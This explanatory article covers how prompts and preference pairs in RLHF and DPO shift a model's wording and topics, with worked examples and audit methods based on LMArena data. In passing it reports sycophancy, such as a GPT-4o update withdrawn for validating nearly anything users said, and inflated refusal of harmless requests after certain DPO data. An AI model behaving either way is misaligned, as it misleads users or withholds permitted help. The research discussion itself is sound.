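# How the Prompts Used in Preference Tuning Change a Language Model's Vocabulary and Topics

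## How preference tuning works and where its prompts enter

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It changes how the model writes as well as how good its answers are. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on the later stages of training, compares answers from three open models to the same 16 prompts. Before preference tuning, an answer tended to be a single block of prose, and afterwards the same facts came as a definition followed by headers and numbered lists.

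Vocabulary may shift in the same way. Words such as "delve" suddenly became more common in scientific English once chatbots came into wide use, and some researchers attribute this to learning from human feedback. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that conclusive evidence for that link is still missing. The link is hard to establish partly because a finished model has gone through several kinds of training, each with its own data, and any of them could have caused the overuse.

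### From base model to tuned model

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across an enormous collection of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data for every stage. The first and largest part of its base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model starts with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

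The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with answers to imitate. The version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary chat used 2,152,112 prompts at this stage. Preference tuning follows, using data in which each item holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The preference may come from a person, from another language model acting as judge, or from a rule of thumb, such as always preferring the answer of the larger of two models. Olmo 3 used 259,922 prompts for preference tuning, about an eighth as many as for SFT.

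Preference tuning teaches a model the difference between two answers, so the rejected answer matters as well as the preferred one. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate version of Olmo 3 to imitate preferred answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired those answers with rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained on the contrast, the average rose to 72.9. The experiment measured skill, not wording, but the same reasoning applies to wording. A model can pick up a habit from any difference between the two answers, even if no rater had it in mind.

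After preference tuning, Olmo 3 went through more reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable results. All training after the base model is called post-training. Comparing a base model with a released chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, and isolating the effect of preference tuning requires the checkpoints in between.

### The objective, and the prompts inside it

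The older method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, with three sets of prompts. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For another 33,000, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer by predicting how much raters would like it. The last 31,000 had no human labels. The language model wrote answers to them, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores.

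Prompts enter RLHF twice after SFT. One set determines what the reward model can learn about raters' preferences, and the other is used to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An auditor who has only one of the two lists knows only part of the prompt distribution (the prompts used in training and the share of each kind).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of the goal. Training looks for the model that makes the following as large as possible:

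average over prompts x in D of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here x is a prompt drawn from D, the set of training prompts, so each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of D. The letter y stands for an answer that the model under training writes to x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score, averaged over such answers. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model under training gives to y, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which tuning starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward, and β times the divergence is the KL penalty. According to Rafailov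 and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The Bradley–Terry model relates scores to choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the model predicts that the rater will pick it 73% of the time. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which language model is best.

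For a single prompt the best solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal tuned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model answers a question in prose with probability 80% and with a list with probability 20%, and the reward model scores the list one point higher, which corresponds to winning 73 of 100 comparisons. The list's probability rises to 40% with β = 1, to 65% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A moderate preference can therefore become almost the only thing the model does. Two answers with equal scores keep their original ratio, and an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

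The prompt set D does not appear in that solution. If the reward were right for every prompt, and the model could fit each prompt separately, the mix of training prompts would not matter as long as each had some chance of being sampled. Real training meets neither condition. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and one set of weights produces the answers to every prompt, so what the model learns on some prompts changes its answers to others.

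Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express an answer's reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rejected answer's reward is subtracted from the preferred answer's. A developer can compute the resulting difference directly from the pair and the two models, and training increases this difference.

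With DPO, the only prompts to inspect are those in the preference pairs. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, class DPO as an offline method, meaning that it learns from answers collected beforehand. It therefore takes less compute but is more vulnerable to gaps in the data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small example in which the probability of the rejected answer falls to zero. The DPO loss is then at its minimum for almost any split of the remaining probability between the preferred answer and one that the pairs never covered. In principle, a phrase or topic could therefore become more common without appearing in any training pair. DPO is equivalent to RLHF when the data cover the possible answers well and the model is fitted ideally, so auditors should not assume that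 the two methods change vocabulary and topics in the same way.

### Three choices that make a preference dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as three probabilities multiplied together:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer A, answer B | prompt) × Pr(label | answer A, answer B, prompt)

Preference tuning requires choosing the prompts, how to produce the candidate answers, and who or what labels those answers. We can illustrate these choices by starting with an invented prompt, "Where should I spend a long weekend in October?", and changing one choice at a time.

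The mix of prompts in a preference dataset affects which topics help an answer win. If most prompts ask for travel suggestions, an answer that names towns and walks will tend to beat one that dwells on the environmental impact of flying, which the user did not ask about. Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets they studied, where an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The same sentences might win if the dataset included questions about carbon footprints. Without such questions, a reward model may learn to penalize the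 topic even where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not train a model to test it.

The next step is to generate candidate answers. If both answers to the October question are bulleted lists of cities, the model can't learn from the label whether to prefer lists or prose. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which are the ways paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the labels. The method of generating answers affects how they differ, as two datasets show. Raters for both PRISM and Community Alignment were instructed to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models with a high degree of randomness, and the answers differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values,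 and those differed more in subject matter. For the October question, PRISM's method might produce a chatty answer and a stiff one, while Community Alignment's might produce one answer that recommends a luxury hotel and another that recommends a campsite.

The result of preference tuning can depend even on who or what wrote the preferred answers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of preferred refusal for the safety part of its DPO data. Refusals from a human-written collection were improbable under the SFT model, and training the model to prefer them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. Refusals that the SFT model generated itself, when given a suitable instruction, taught it to decline unsafe requests without those effects.

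The number of prompts on a subject is a poor predictor of what a model will learn. Ettinger and colleagues combined 50,000 examples from their general mix with 50,000 from a single domain, testing one domain at a time. Adding coding prompts lowered the model's scores on coding benchmarks. The researchers think this is because DPO trains on the contrast between the responses in each pair, which doesn't consistently match the subject of the prompts.

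Labels come last, and two raters given the same pair of answers to the October question, a wisecrack and a sober itinerary, may well disagree about which is better. In data from Reddit, where upvotes serve as labels, a flippant joke in place of substantive advice raises an answer's predicted chance of winning. In HH-RLHF, a collection of ratings of assistant answers from Anthropic, such a joke lowers that chance. Movva and colleagues held answer length constant in this comparison, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone. A clean test would have both groups of raters label the same pairs.

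### Where a change appears, and when it is unintended

The sustainability case depends on the difference between the prompt topic, which is what the user asks about, and the answer topic, which is what the model brings up in reply. A list of training prompts shows the prompt topics but is only a rough guide to the answer topics. A dataset with no questions about climate can still change how often a model mentions climate, because candidate answers to questions about holidays, cooking or cars may mention it and be preferred or rejected for that reason.

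Preference tuning can change a model's words or topics on the prompts used in training, on similar prompts left out of training, or on largely unrelated prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested the second case with prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. The researchers tested less similar prompts only informally. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the data was in English. Both sets of results show the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, and both concern behaviour that the developers wanted to spread to new prompts.

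Spillover is a change in a model's answers to one kind of prompt caused by training only on other kinds. Unwanted habits can spread this way too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a recent case in which creature words that earned reward under one personality prompt also became more common without it.

A change is unintended when the developers did not set out to produce it, even if raters approved of it. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it three days later because the model validated nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, users in side-by-side trials had preferred the update and the offline benchmarks looked good, though expert testers said it "felt off". The training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which recorded real preferences, but OpenAI did not want the resulting behavior.

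Whether an effect of tuning is intended can also depend on how the model will be used. Ettinger and colleagues found that preferred answers were longer than rejected ones, whether a GPT model or the larger-model rule had picked them, and that models learned to write longer answers as well as better ones. The extra length helped on reasoning tasks, but the team considered it a fault in ordinary chat, so in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

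Many people who use a model never rated its answers, and their preferences may differ from the raters'. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. They also note that the contractors had not written the prompts they judged and could misread what a user wanted. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. People also disagree about format. In Community Alignment, an answer in paragraphs was much less likely to win than one in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters leaned the other way. Standard RLHF does not explicitly account for such disagreement. It scores answers the same way for everybody, so users who prefer paragraphs still get lists.

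## How training on one prompt changes answers to others

Preference tuning rewards an answer as a whole, so it also makes the model more likely to use words that just happened to be in a good answer. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, those words can become more common in its answers to other prompts too.

### Credit goes to the whole answer

In RLHF the reward model gives one score to a finished answer. The language model, however, writes the answer token by token, and the log-probability of the whole is a sum with one term for each token:

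log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

To make a good answer more likely, training has to raise this sum. It multiplies the gradient of each term by an advantage, a number that is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) shows that when the reward comes only at the end of an answer and is much larger than the model's running estimates of it, most tokens in the answer get an advantage of the same sign. If a good answer about tax deadlines contains the word "crucial", the update makes both "crucial" and the correct date more likely at the points where they appear.

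Training can even reinforce mistakes in this way. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The query's other rewards outweigh the penalty for the error, so the training method credits every token in the query, including the wrong column name.

DPO has no reward model but treats answers in much the same way. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the training signal for each token. It pushes up every token in the preferred answer and pushes down every token in the rejected one, with both pushes scaled by a factor that reflects how well the model already separates the two answers. The signal does not distinguish the words that affected the rater's choice from the rest.

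One lucky answer does little harm. If "crucial" is as common in poor answers as in good ones, the pushes roughly cancel over many samples. A lasting change needs an association between the word and the reward, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for its effect. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any trait of an answer. For the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, with β as the weight of the KL penalty, it reads:

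change in the trait's rate on prompt x = Cov( g(y), exp(r(x, y)/β) ) / Z(x)

Here g(y) is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and r(x, y) is the reward. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β). Both are computed over the reference model's answers, before any tuning. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their formula looks slightly different.)

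Suppose raters prefer thorough answers and don't care whether an answer contains the word "crucial", so the reward is 1 for any thorough answer and 0 for any brief one. Half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are thorough and half are brief. "Crucial" appears in 15% of the thorough answers and 5% of the brief ones, or 10% overall. With β = 1, tuning raises the share of thorough answers from 50% to 73%, and the share of answers containing "crucial" from 10% to 12.3%. With β = 0.1, nearly every answer is thorough and the share containing "crucial" approaches 15%. It can't go higher, because thorough answers get the same reward with or without the word.

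When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on whether answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. When the penalty is weak, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest and even reverse the direction. Comparing average scores is therefore a sound first check, but it isn't enough when the penalty is weak.

Quirks in individual ratings don't necessarily produce such an association. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), deviations fade as ratings accumulate if they are independent and average to zero, but a systematic shift can persist into the reward model and then into the tuned model. No one has measured how large this effect is in actual RLHF systems.

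Shapira and colleagues also assume that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt. When it is rewarded for thorough answers, it may learn to write them, or it may partly learn to write "crucial" more often, which can affect its answers to prompts where thoroughness didn't matter.

### One set of weights for every prompt

Ren and Sutherland ask what happens to the model's prediction on a prompt x′ after one small training step on a different prompt x with answer y. For the simplest case, in which the model predicts a single token, they split the change into three factors:

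Δ log π(·|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left side lists the change in log-probability for every token the model could produce on x′. η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The formula leaves out an error that shrinks with η². Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the factors normalization (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G). They are easiest to follow from right to left.

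The prediction gap is the size and direction of the training signal. In SFT, it is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, so the push towards a target word is strong when the model gives that word a probability of 1% and almost zero when it gives it 99%. DPO has one gap for the preferred answer and another, with its sign reversed, for the rejected answer. Both gaps shrink as the model learns to tell the two answers apart.

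The similarity between the two prompts determines how much of that push reaches x′. A network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. K, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures similarity by comparing how the logits on the two prompts respond to changes in the weights. The step carries over to x′ if the same weights affect both sets of logits in the same direction, but it barely changes the model's output on x′ if the two prompts depend on unrelated weights. This measure may not match a person's idea of which prompts are alike.

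The normalization factor A depends only on the model's current prediction on x′. It converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probability, keeping the total probability at one. When one token gains probability, others must therefore lose it, and a token that is already near certainty has little left to gain.

For answers longer than one token, the effects of all the tokens in the training answer add up. Similarity then depends on the prompt together with the answer so far. For example, answers to unrelated questions about soup and pensions may both end with a summary, and a phrase learned at the start of one summary may carry over to the other.

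Ren and Sutherland first illustrated the idea with a small handwritten-digit classifier. Training it on a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network treats the two as similar, but hardly changes its predictions for dissimilar digits. They then fine-tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. During SFT, random strings of words became steadily less likely, while the preferred answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other, unrelated questions. They suggest that this is how a model comes to answer one question with phrases or facts it learned from another.

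Ren and Sutherland also trained the model on one kind of response and measured the effect on others. Texts written by ChatGPT affected one another as if they were very similar, however different their meaning. The researchers suggest that a language model may have favourite idioms that act as a kind of fingerprint, but they left this idea for later work. If they are right, a dataset whose answers all come from one model could spread that model's phrasing across subjects even when the prompts are varied. However, their experiment used SFT rather than preference tuning.

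The decomposition has limits as a tool for audits. It assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and that the answers are fixed in advance, as they are in SFT and ordinary DPO. Ren and Sutherland say that it doesn't directly apply to standard RLHF, where the model writes new answers as it learns. Ren's thesis does extend the approach to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The calculation also takes a lot of computation when answers are long. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the answer to keep the problem manageable.

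### A worked example with three prompts

A model with two adjustable weights is enough to show how a word spreads. Suppose the word has a probability of 1% on every prompt before training. Its logit, measured against all other words together, is

z(x) = b + w · φ(x)

and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bias b is fixed at −4.6, which corresponds to 1%. The vector w holds the two weights, both zero at the start, and φ(x) describes the prompt with two numbers. Let the first number mark a casual style and the second mark gardening as the subject.

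The training prompt is a casual question about gardening, so φ = (1, 1). A casual question about cooking, which is not in the training set, has φ = (1, 0). A request for a contract clause has φ = (0, 0). Suppose answers containing the word earn reward on the gardening prompt, and many small updates add up to a step of size 1 along that prompt's φ. The weights become w = (1, 1).

| Prompt | φ(x) | Rise in logit | Probability after training |
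|---|---|---|---|
| Casual gardening question (trained) | (1, 1) | 2 | 6.9% |
| Casual cooking question (untrained) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.7% |
| Contract clause (untrained) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0% |

The word is now nearly three times as common in answers about cooking, though no training prompt mentioned cooking. The example shows all three factors. Similarity is the product of each prompt's φ and the gardening prompt's φ, which gives 2, 1 and 0. The prediction gap set the direction and size of the step. Because of normalization, the word's odds on the gardening prompt rose by a factor of 7.4, but its probability rose by slightly less.

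The word's probability in the contract clause stays at 1% only because the bias is fixed. If training could also change the bias, the same step would raise that probability to 2.7%. Real networks have many weights, and nobody knows in advance which affect a single subject and which affect all writing. An auditor therefore needs test prompts that vary in how closely they resemble the training prompts. In this example, an auditor would miss the change by testing only contract clauses and overestimate how far it spread by testing only gardening prompts.

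### What the objective leaves open

The KL penalty limits how far the model departs from the reference model only on the training prompts, because the RLHF objective averages the penalty, like the reward, over those prompts. A change in the model's answers to any other prompt, however large, adds nothing to the penalty. The DPO loss has the same property, because it is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset and β acts only through those pairs.

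In the small model above, the logit on the gardening prompt depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the settings (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the word a probability of 6.9% there. They earn the same reward and incur the same KL penalty, so the objective ranks them equally. On the cooking prompt, however, they give the word probabilities of 6.9%, 2.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Training arrived at (1, 1) because gradient steps started from zero and followed the features of the training prompt. The word's probability on the cooking prompt, which was absent from training, therefore depended on how the network and the learning method generalized.

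The penalty can still help indirectly. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point on the training prompts, which usually means smaller changes to the shared weights. But a low KL on the training prompts doesn't guarantee low drift on other prompts. Adding prompts does change the objective. If the training set also included casual cooking questions where using the word lowered the reward, and these added a step of −1 along (1, 0), the weights would end at (0, 1), and the word would have a probability of 2.7% on gardening prompts and 1.0% on cooking prompts.

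In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment close to this toy model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, on a single maths problem, then repeated this with other problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the KL term compared the models only on that problem. Training on one of these problems raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as after training on 1,209 problems. Part of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the model's answers. Training on a single maths problem also raised scores on non-mathematical reasoning questions, in one case from 48.0% to 55.8%.

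The model also used "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its answers to the test problems, although the reward depended only on the final answer. These words may have accompanied useful checking. After about 1,400 steps of training on a problem about wind pressure on a sail, the model's answers to that problem had become a multilingual jumble mixed with correct working, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate. Its answers to the training problem were therefore a very poor guide to how it answered other problems.

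This training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule checks whether the answer is right. The result shows how widely training on one prompt can affect answers to others, but not how widely a preference for certain words would spread in preference tuning.

### The squeezing effect in DPO

Besides strengthening words from answers that did well, DPO can strengthen phrases that appear in neither answer of a pair. This second effect occurs because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which can make other phrases more likely when the model was already unlikely to write that answer.

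Suppose a model has four possible next phrases, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Using gradient descent to make one phrase less likely lowers its logit and raises the logit of each other phrase in proportion to that other phrase's current probability, so the most likely of the others gets the largest increase. The table compares the result of one large step against the least likely phrase with that of the same step against the most likely one.

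| Phrase | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

D's probability started below 1%, but A's rose by more than eight percentage points, most of which came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single prediction, the probability of the rejected option must fall and that of the most likely remaining option must rise. Other likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the starting distribution is already peaked or the rejected option is very unlikely.

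Both conditions are common in DPO on answers collected beforehand. People or other models wrote the answers, so the model being tuned may assign low probability to both answers in a pair. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO made the preferred answers, the rejected answers and every other type of response they had prepared less probable. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the log-likelihood of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the preferred answer's log-likelihood had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90.

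They tested the explanation by including both answers of each pair in SFT, which made the rejected answers more probable before DPO began. The squeezing was then weaker. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise traces the effect to "easy negatives", answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO reduces its training signal on such pairs, but often not by enough.

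DPO may therefore amplify phrases the SFT model already favoured, even if raters never preferred them. Ren and Sutherland think this could explain why some tuned models repeat themselves. But they didn't count overused words, and they note that the effect is more complicated in full answers, where upward and downward pushes on probability interact. An auditor could look for signs of squeezing by checking whether the words that gain probability already had a high probability in context under the SFT model, including words that are equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

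### How much of an answer changes

Evidence from RLVR suggests that tuning does not disturb a model's word choices everywhere. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with versions trained by two reinforcement learning recipes. The researchers used the trained models' answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At every token in these answers, they gave the base model and the trained model the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and at most 0.69.

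The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under the DAPO training recipe and at more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO uses no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why most predictions barely changed. Where the predictions diverged, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds a similar pattern inside a network trained with GRPO, where substantial change was concentrated in about ten of the tracked internal features.

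Changing a few tokens had a large effect on accuracy. The Qwen team let the base model write but used the trained SimpleRL model's choice at positions where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, about 38 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices erased the gain. Most of the replacements looked reasonable, but each changed the text that followed.

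For the same reason, a model could match its predecessor at nearly every position and still write noticeably different prose. One changed choice near the start, such as opening with a heading, can lead to a different answer. The divergence measure is also insensitive to changes in rare words. In the three-prompt example, the word's rise from 1% to 2.7% on the cooking question gives a divergence of about 0.002, well below the 0.01 that the Qwen team used as a cutoff for low-divergence tokens.

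There are also reasons to doubt that maths training resembles preference tuning. A maths reward depends on the final answer, so it does little to encourage changes in wording that don't affect the result, whereas raters respond to tone, format and choice of subject. Much of a mathematical solution also allows little choice of token. The tokens with low divergence were mostly numerals, operators and other parts of expressions, where both models were already confident. An open question about a holiday or a poem has far more equally good answers, so a small preference can more easily change which one the model gives.

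The source of the training answers may matter too. In RLVR the model learns from answers it has just written, while DPO often uses text from other sources. The Qwen team found that SFT, which also learns from outside text, changed predictions at many more positions than RLVR did. They did not test DPO or RLHF with a learned reward model, so an auditor can't use the 83% and 98% figures to estimate how much of an ordinary chat answer preference tuning leaves unchanged.

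## Taking stock of the prompts and the preference data

Before training starts, an auditor can check which prompts, answers and labels the model will learn from. Listing the prompts shows what users ask about, and comparing the paired answers shows what the model could learn about each subject. Nobody can predict exactly how far a habit will spread from one prompt to another.

### Making an inventory of the prompts

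Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a detailed inventory of data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMArena uses the votes to rank models, and developers also train on them. The dataset holds 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025.

The language model GPT-5 mini first described each prompt in 12 to 20 English words covering both the subject and the task. Clustering the raw prompts tends to group them by wording, so without this step a request for a poem about a spreadsheet could end up among requests for help with spreadsheets. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the k-means algorithm sorted the lists into 400 clusters. The researchers had tried between 100 and 600 clusters. More clusters gave more specific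 topics but left fewer votes in each.

GPT-5 mini named each cluster by reading examples from inside it and near misses from outside, then writing a label that covered the examples but not the near misses. A larger model, GPT-5.2, arranged the 400 clusters under broader headings. Jung and colleagues corrected the result by hand, adding 10% of the broader headings and moving 13% of the clusters. An auditor should expect to do similar work, since a fully automatic version had mixed broad and narrow headings at the same level.

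The auditor then compares each topic's share of the prompts with its expected share in use, which might come from product logs or, for a new product, from an estimate. Jung and colleagues imagine a team building a tutoring app for teenagers. If a fifth of the app's questions were about history, LMArena's data would be a poor match, because its history and geopolitics topic makes up only 2.1% of the prompts.

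Clustering finds only topics that are in the data, so it can't reveal missing ones. To find those, the auditor needs a separate list of expected uses and has to search for training prompts that match each entry. The list should be detailed. One of ten practitioners who tried Jung and colleagues' tool for exploring the topics found that broad categories seemed relevant to the task but some of their subcategories weren't relevant at all. Counting combinations, such as medical questions asked over several turns, also helps, because a combination can be missing even when both parts are common.

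For RLHF, the auditor has to do all this twice, once for each of its two sets of prompts.

### The largest and smallest topics on LMArena

Jung and colleagues' hierarchy has eight broad headings, 53 mid-level topics and 400 fine-grained ones. Programming and AI make up the largest share, with about 30% of all prompts under the headings for software development, infrastructure, and data and AI. The other headings cover science and education, creative work, everyday life, business, and specialist subjects such as religion and medicine. The paper shows most topic sizes only as areas on a chart, so readers can't tell which of the 400 topics are smallest. The table compares the groups that the paper does give counts for with the average topic sizes.

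| Group of prompts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and AI | about 41,000 | about 30% |
| Maths, by LMArena's own tag | 8,035 | 5.9% |
| History and geopolitics | 2,895 | 2.1% |
| Average mid-level topic | 2,559 | 1.9% |
| Simple greetings | over 1,000 | over 0.7% |
| Average fine-grained topic | 339 | 0.25% |
| "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" | 205 | 0.15% |
| Disputes about human rights | 42 | 0.03% |

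Copies of the strawberry question, which users pass around to test models, outnumber disputes about human rights almost five to one, and every copy counts in training. The 42 disputes come only from the history and geopolitics topic, so there may be a few more elsewhere.

A single user who votes many times can also inflate a topic's share. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session had at least 118 votes. To limit this effect, LMArena counts only one vote per session when it reports topic shares. An auditor who wants to know what a model will train on should count every vote, then count sessions as well to see whether a topic depends on a few conversations.

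### How the method changes the counts

The share of LMArena prompts tagged as "instruction following" fell sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter classifier. On a test sample, the old classifier found 89% of the prompts that belonged in the category, but 43% of the prompts it tagged did not belong. The new one found 70%, and only 11% of its tags were wrong. If 18% of prompts belong in the category, as LMArena's accuracy figures imply, the old classifier would tag 28% of all prompts and the new one 14%, so the tagged share would halve even if users kept asking for the same things.

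Clustering has the same problem. *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2025) grouped about 52,000 English prompts from LMArena into topics and compared two embedding models on a sample of 10,000. One model put questions about AI in a large programming category, while the other gave them their own. An auditor should therefore repeat the inventory with different settings and be cautious about any gap that appears under only one of them.

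Rare prompts are especially easy to miss. Tang and colleagues required at least 20 prompts for a topic and assigned the leftover prompts to existing topics, so a dozen questions about sick farm animals might end up in a topic on pets. The auditor has to search for such prompts directly to find out whether they exist.

### Why a topic can be present and teach nothing about a trait

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up weighted traits, where f₁ is the number of headings and f₂ is 1 if the answer mentions cost and 0 if it doesn't. Its prediction of which answer wins depends on

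r(A) − r(B) = w₁ · (f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂ · (f₂(A) − f₂(B))

If both answers mention cost, or neither does, the cost term is zero and the label carries no information about w₂. A dataset could therefore contain thousands of travel questions and still provide no direct evidence of whether raters like answers that mention cost. DPO also depends on a difference between the two answers, and that difference is always zero if the answers are identical.

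Real reward models are more complicated than a weighted sum, so the score for mentioning cost could still change along with the score for a similar trait that did vary, such as practical detail.

When LMArena users sent greetings such as "hi there", models often gave nearly the same answer, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary. If so, their effects should mostly cancel out in training, but a count of labelled prompts would overstate how informative the data is.

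A single topic provides little evidence about whether voters prefer a particular trait. An average fine-grained topic has 339 votes. If 27.5% are ties, as in the dataset as a whole, about 246 remain. If the paired answers differ on the trait in a tenth of those votes, only about 25 can be used to measure its win rate, and the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. An auditor couldn't distinguish a trait that wins 60% of the time from one that makes no difference.

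### Finding the traits that vary and the ones that win

An auditor could test a list of likely traits, such as humour or hedging, but would miss anything not on the list. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds traits in the data without such a list.

Movva and colleagues begin by turning each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's. The result reflects how the answers differ in meaning, but its individual numbers are hard to interpret. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign indicates which answer has more of the trait that the feature represents.

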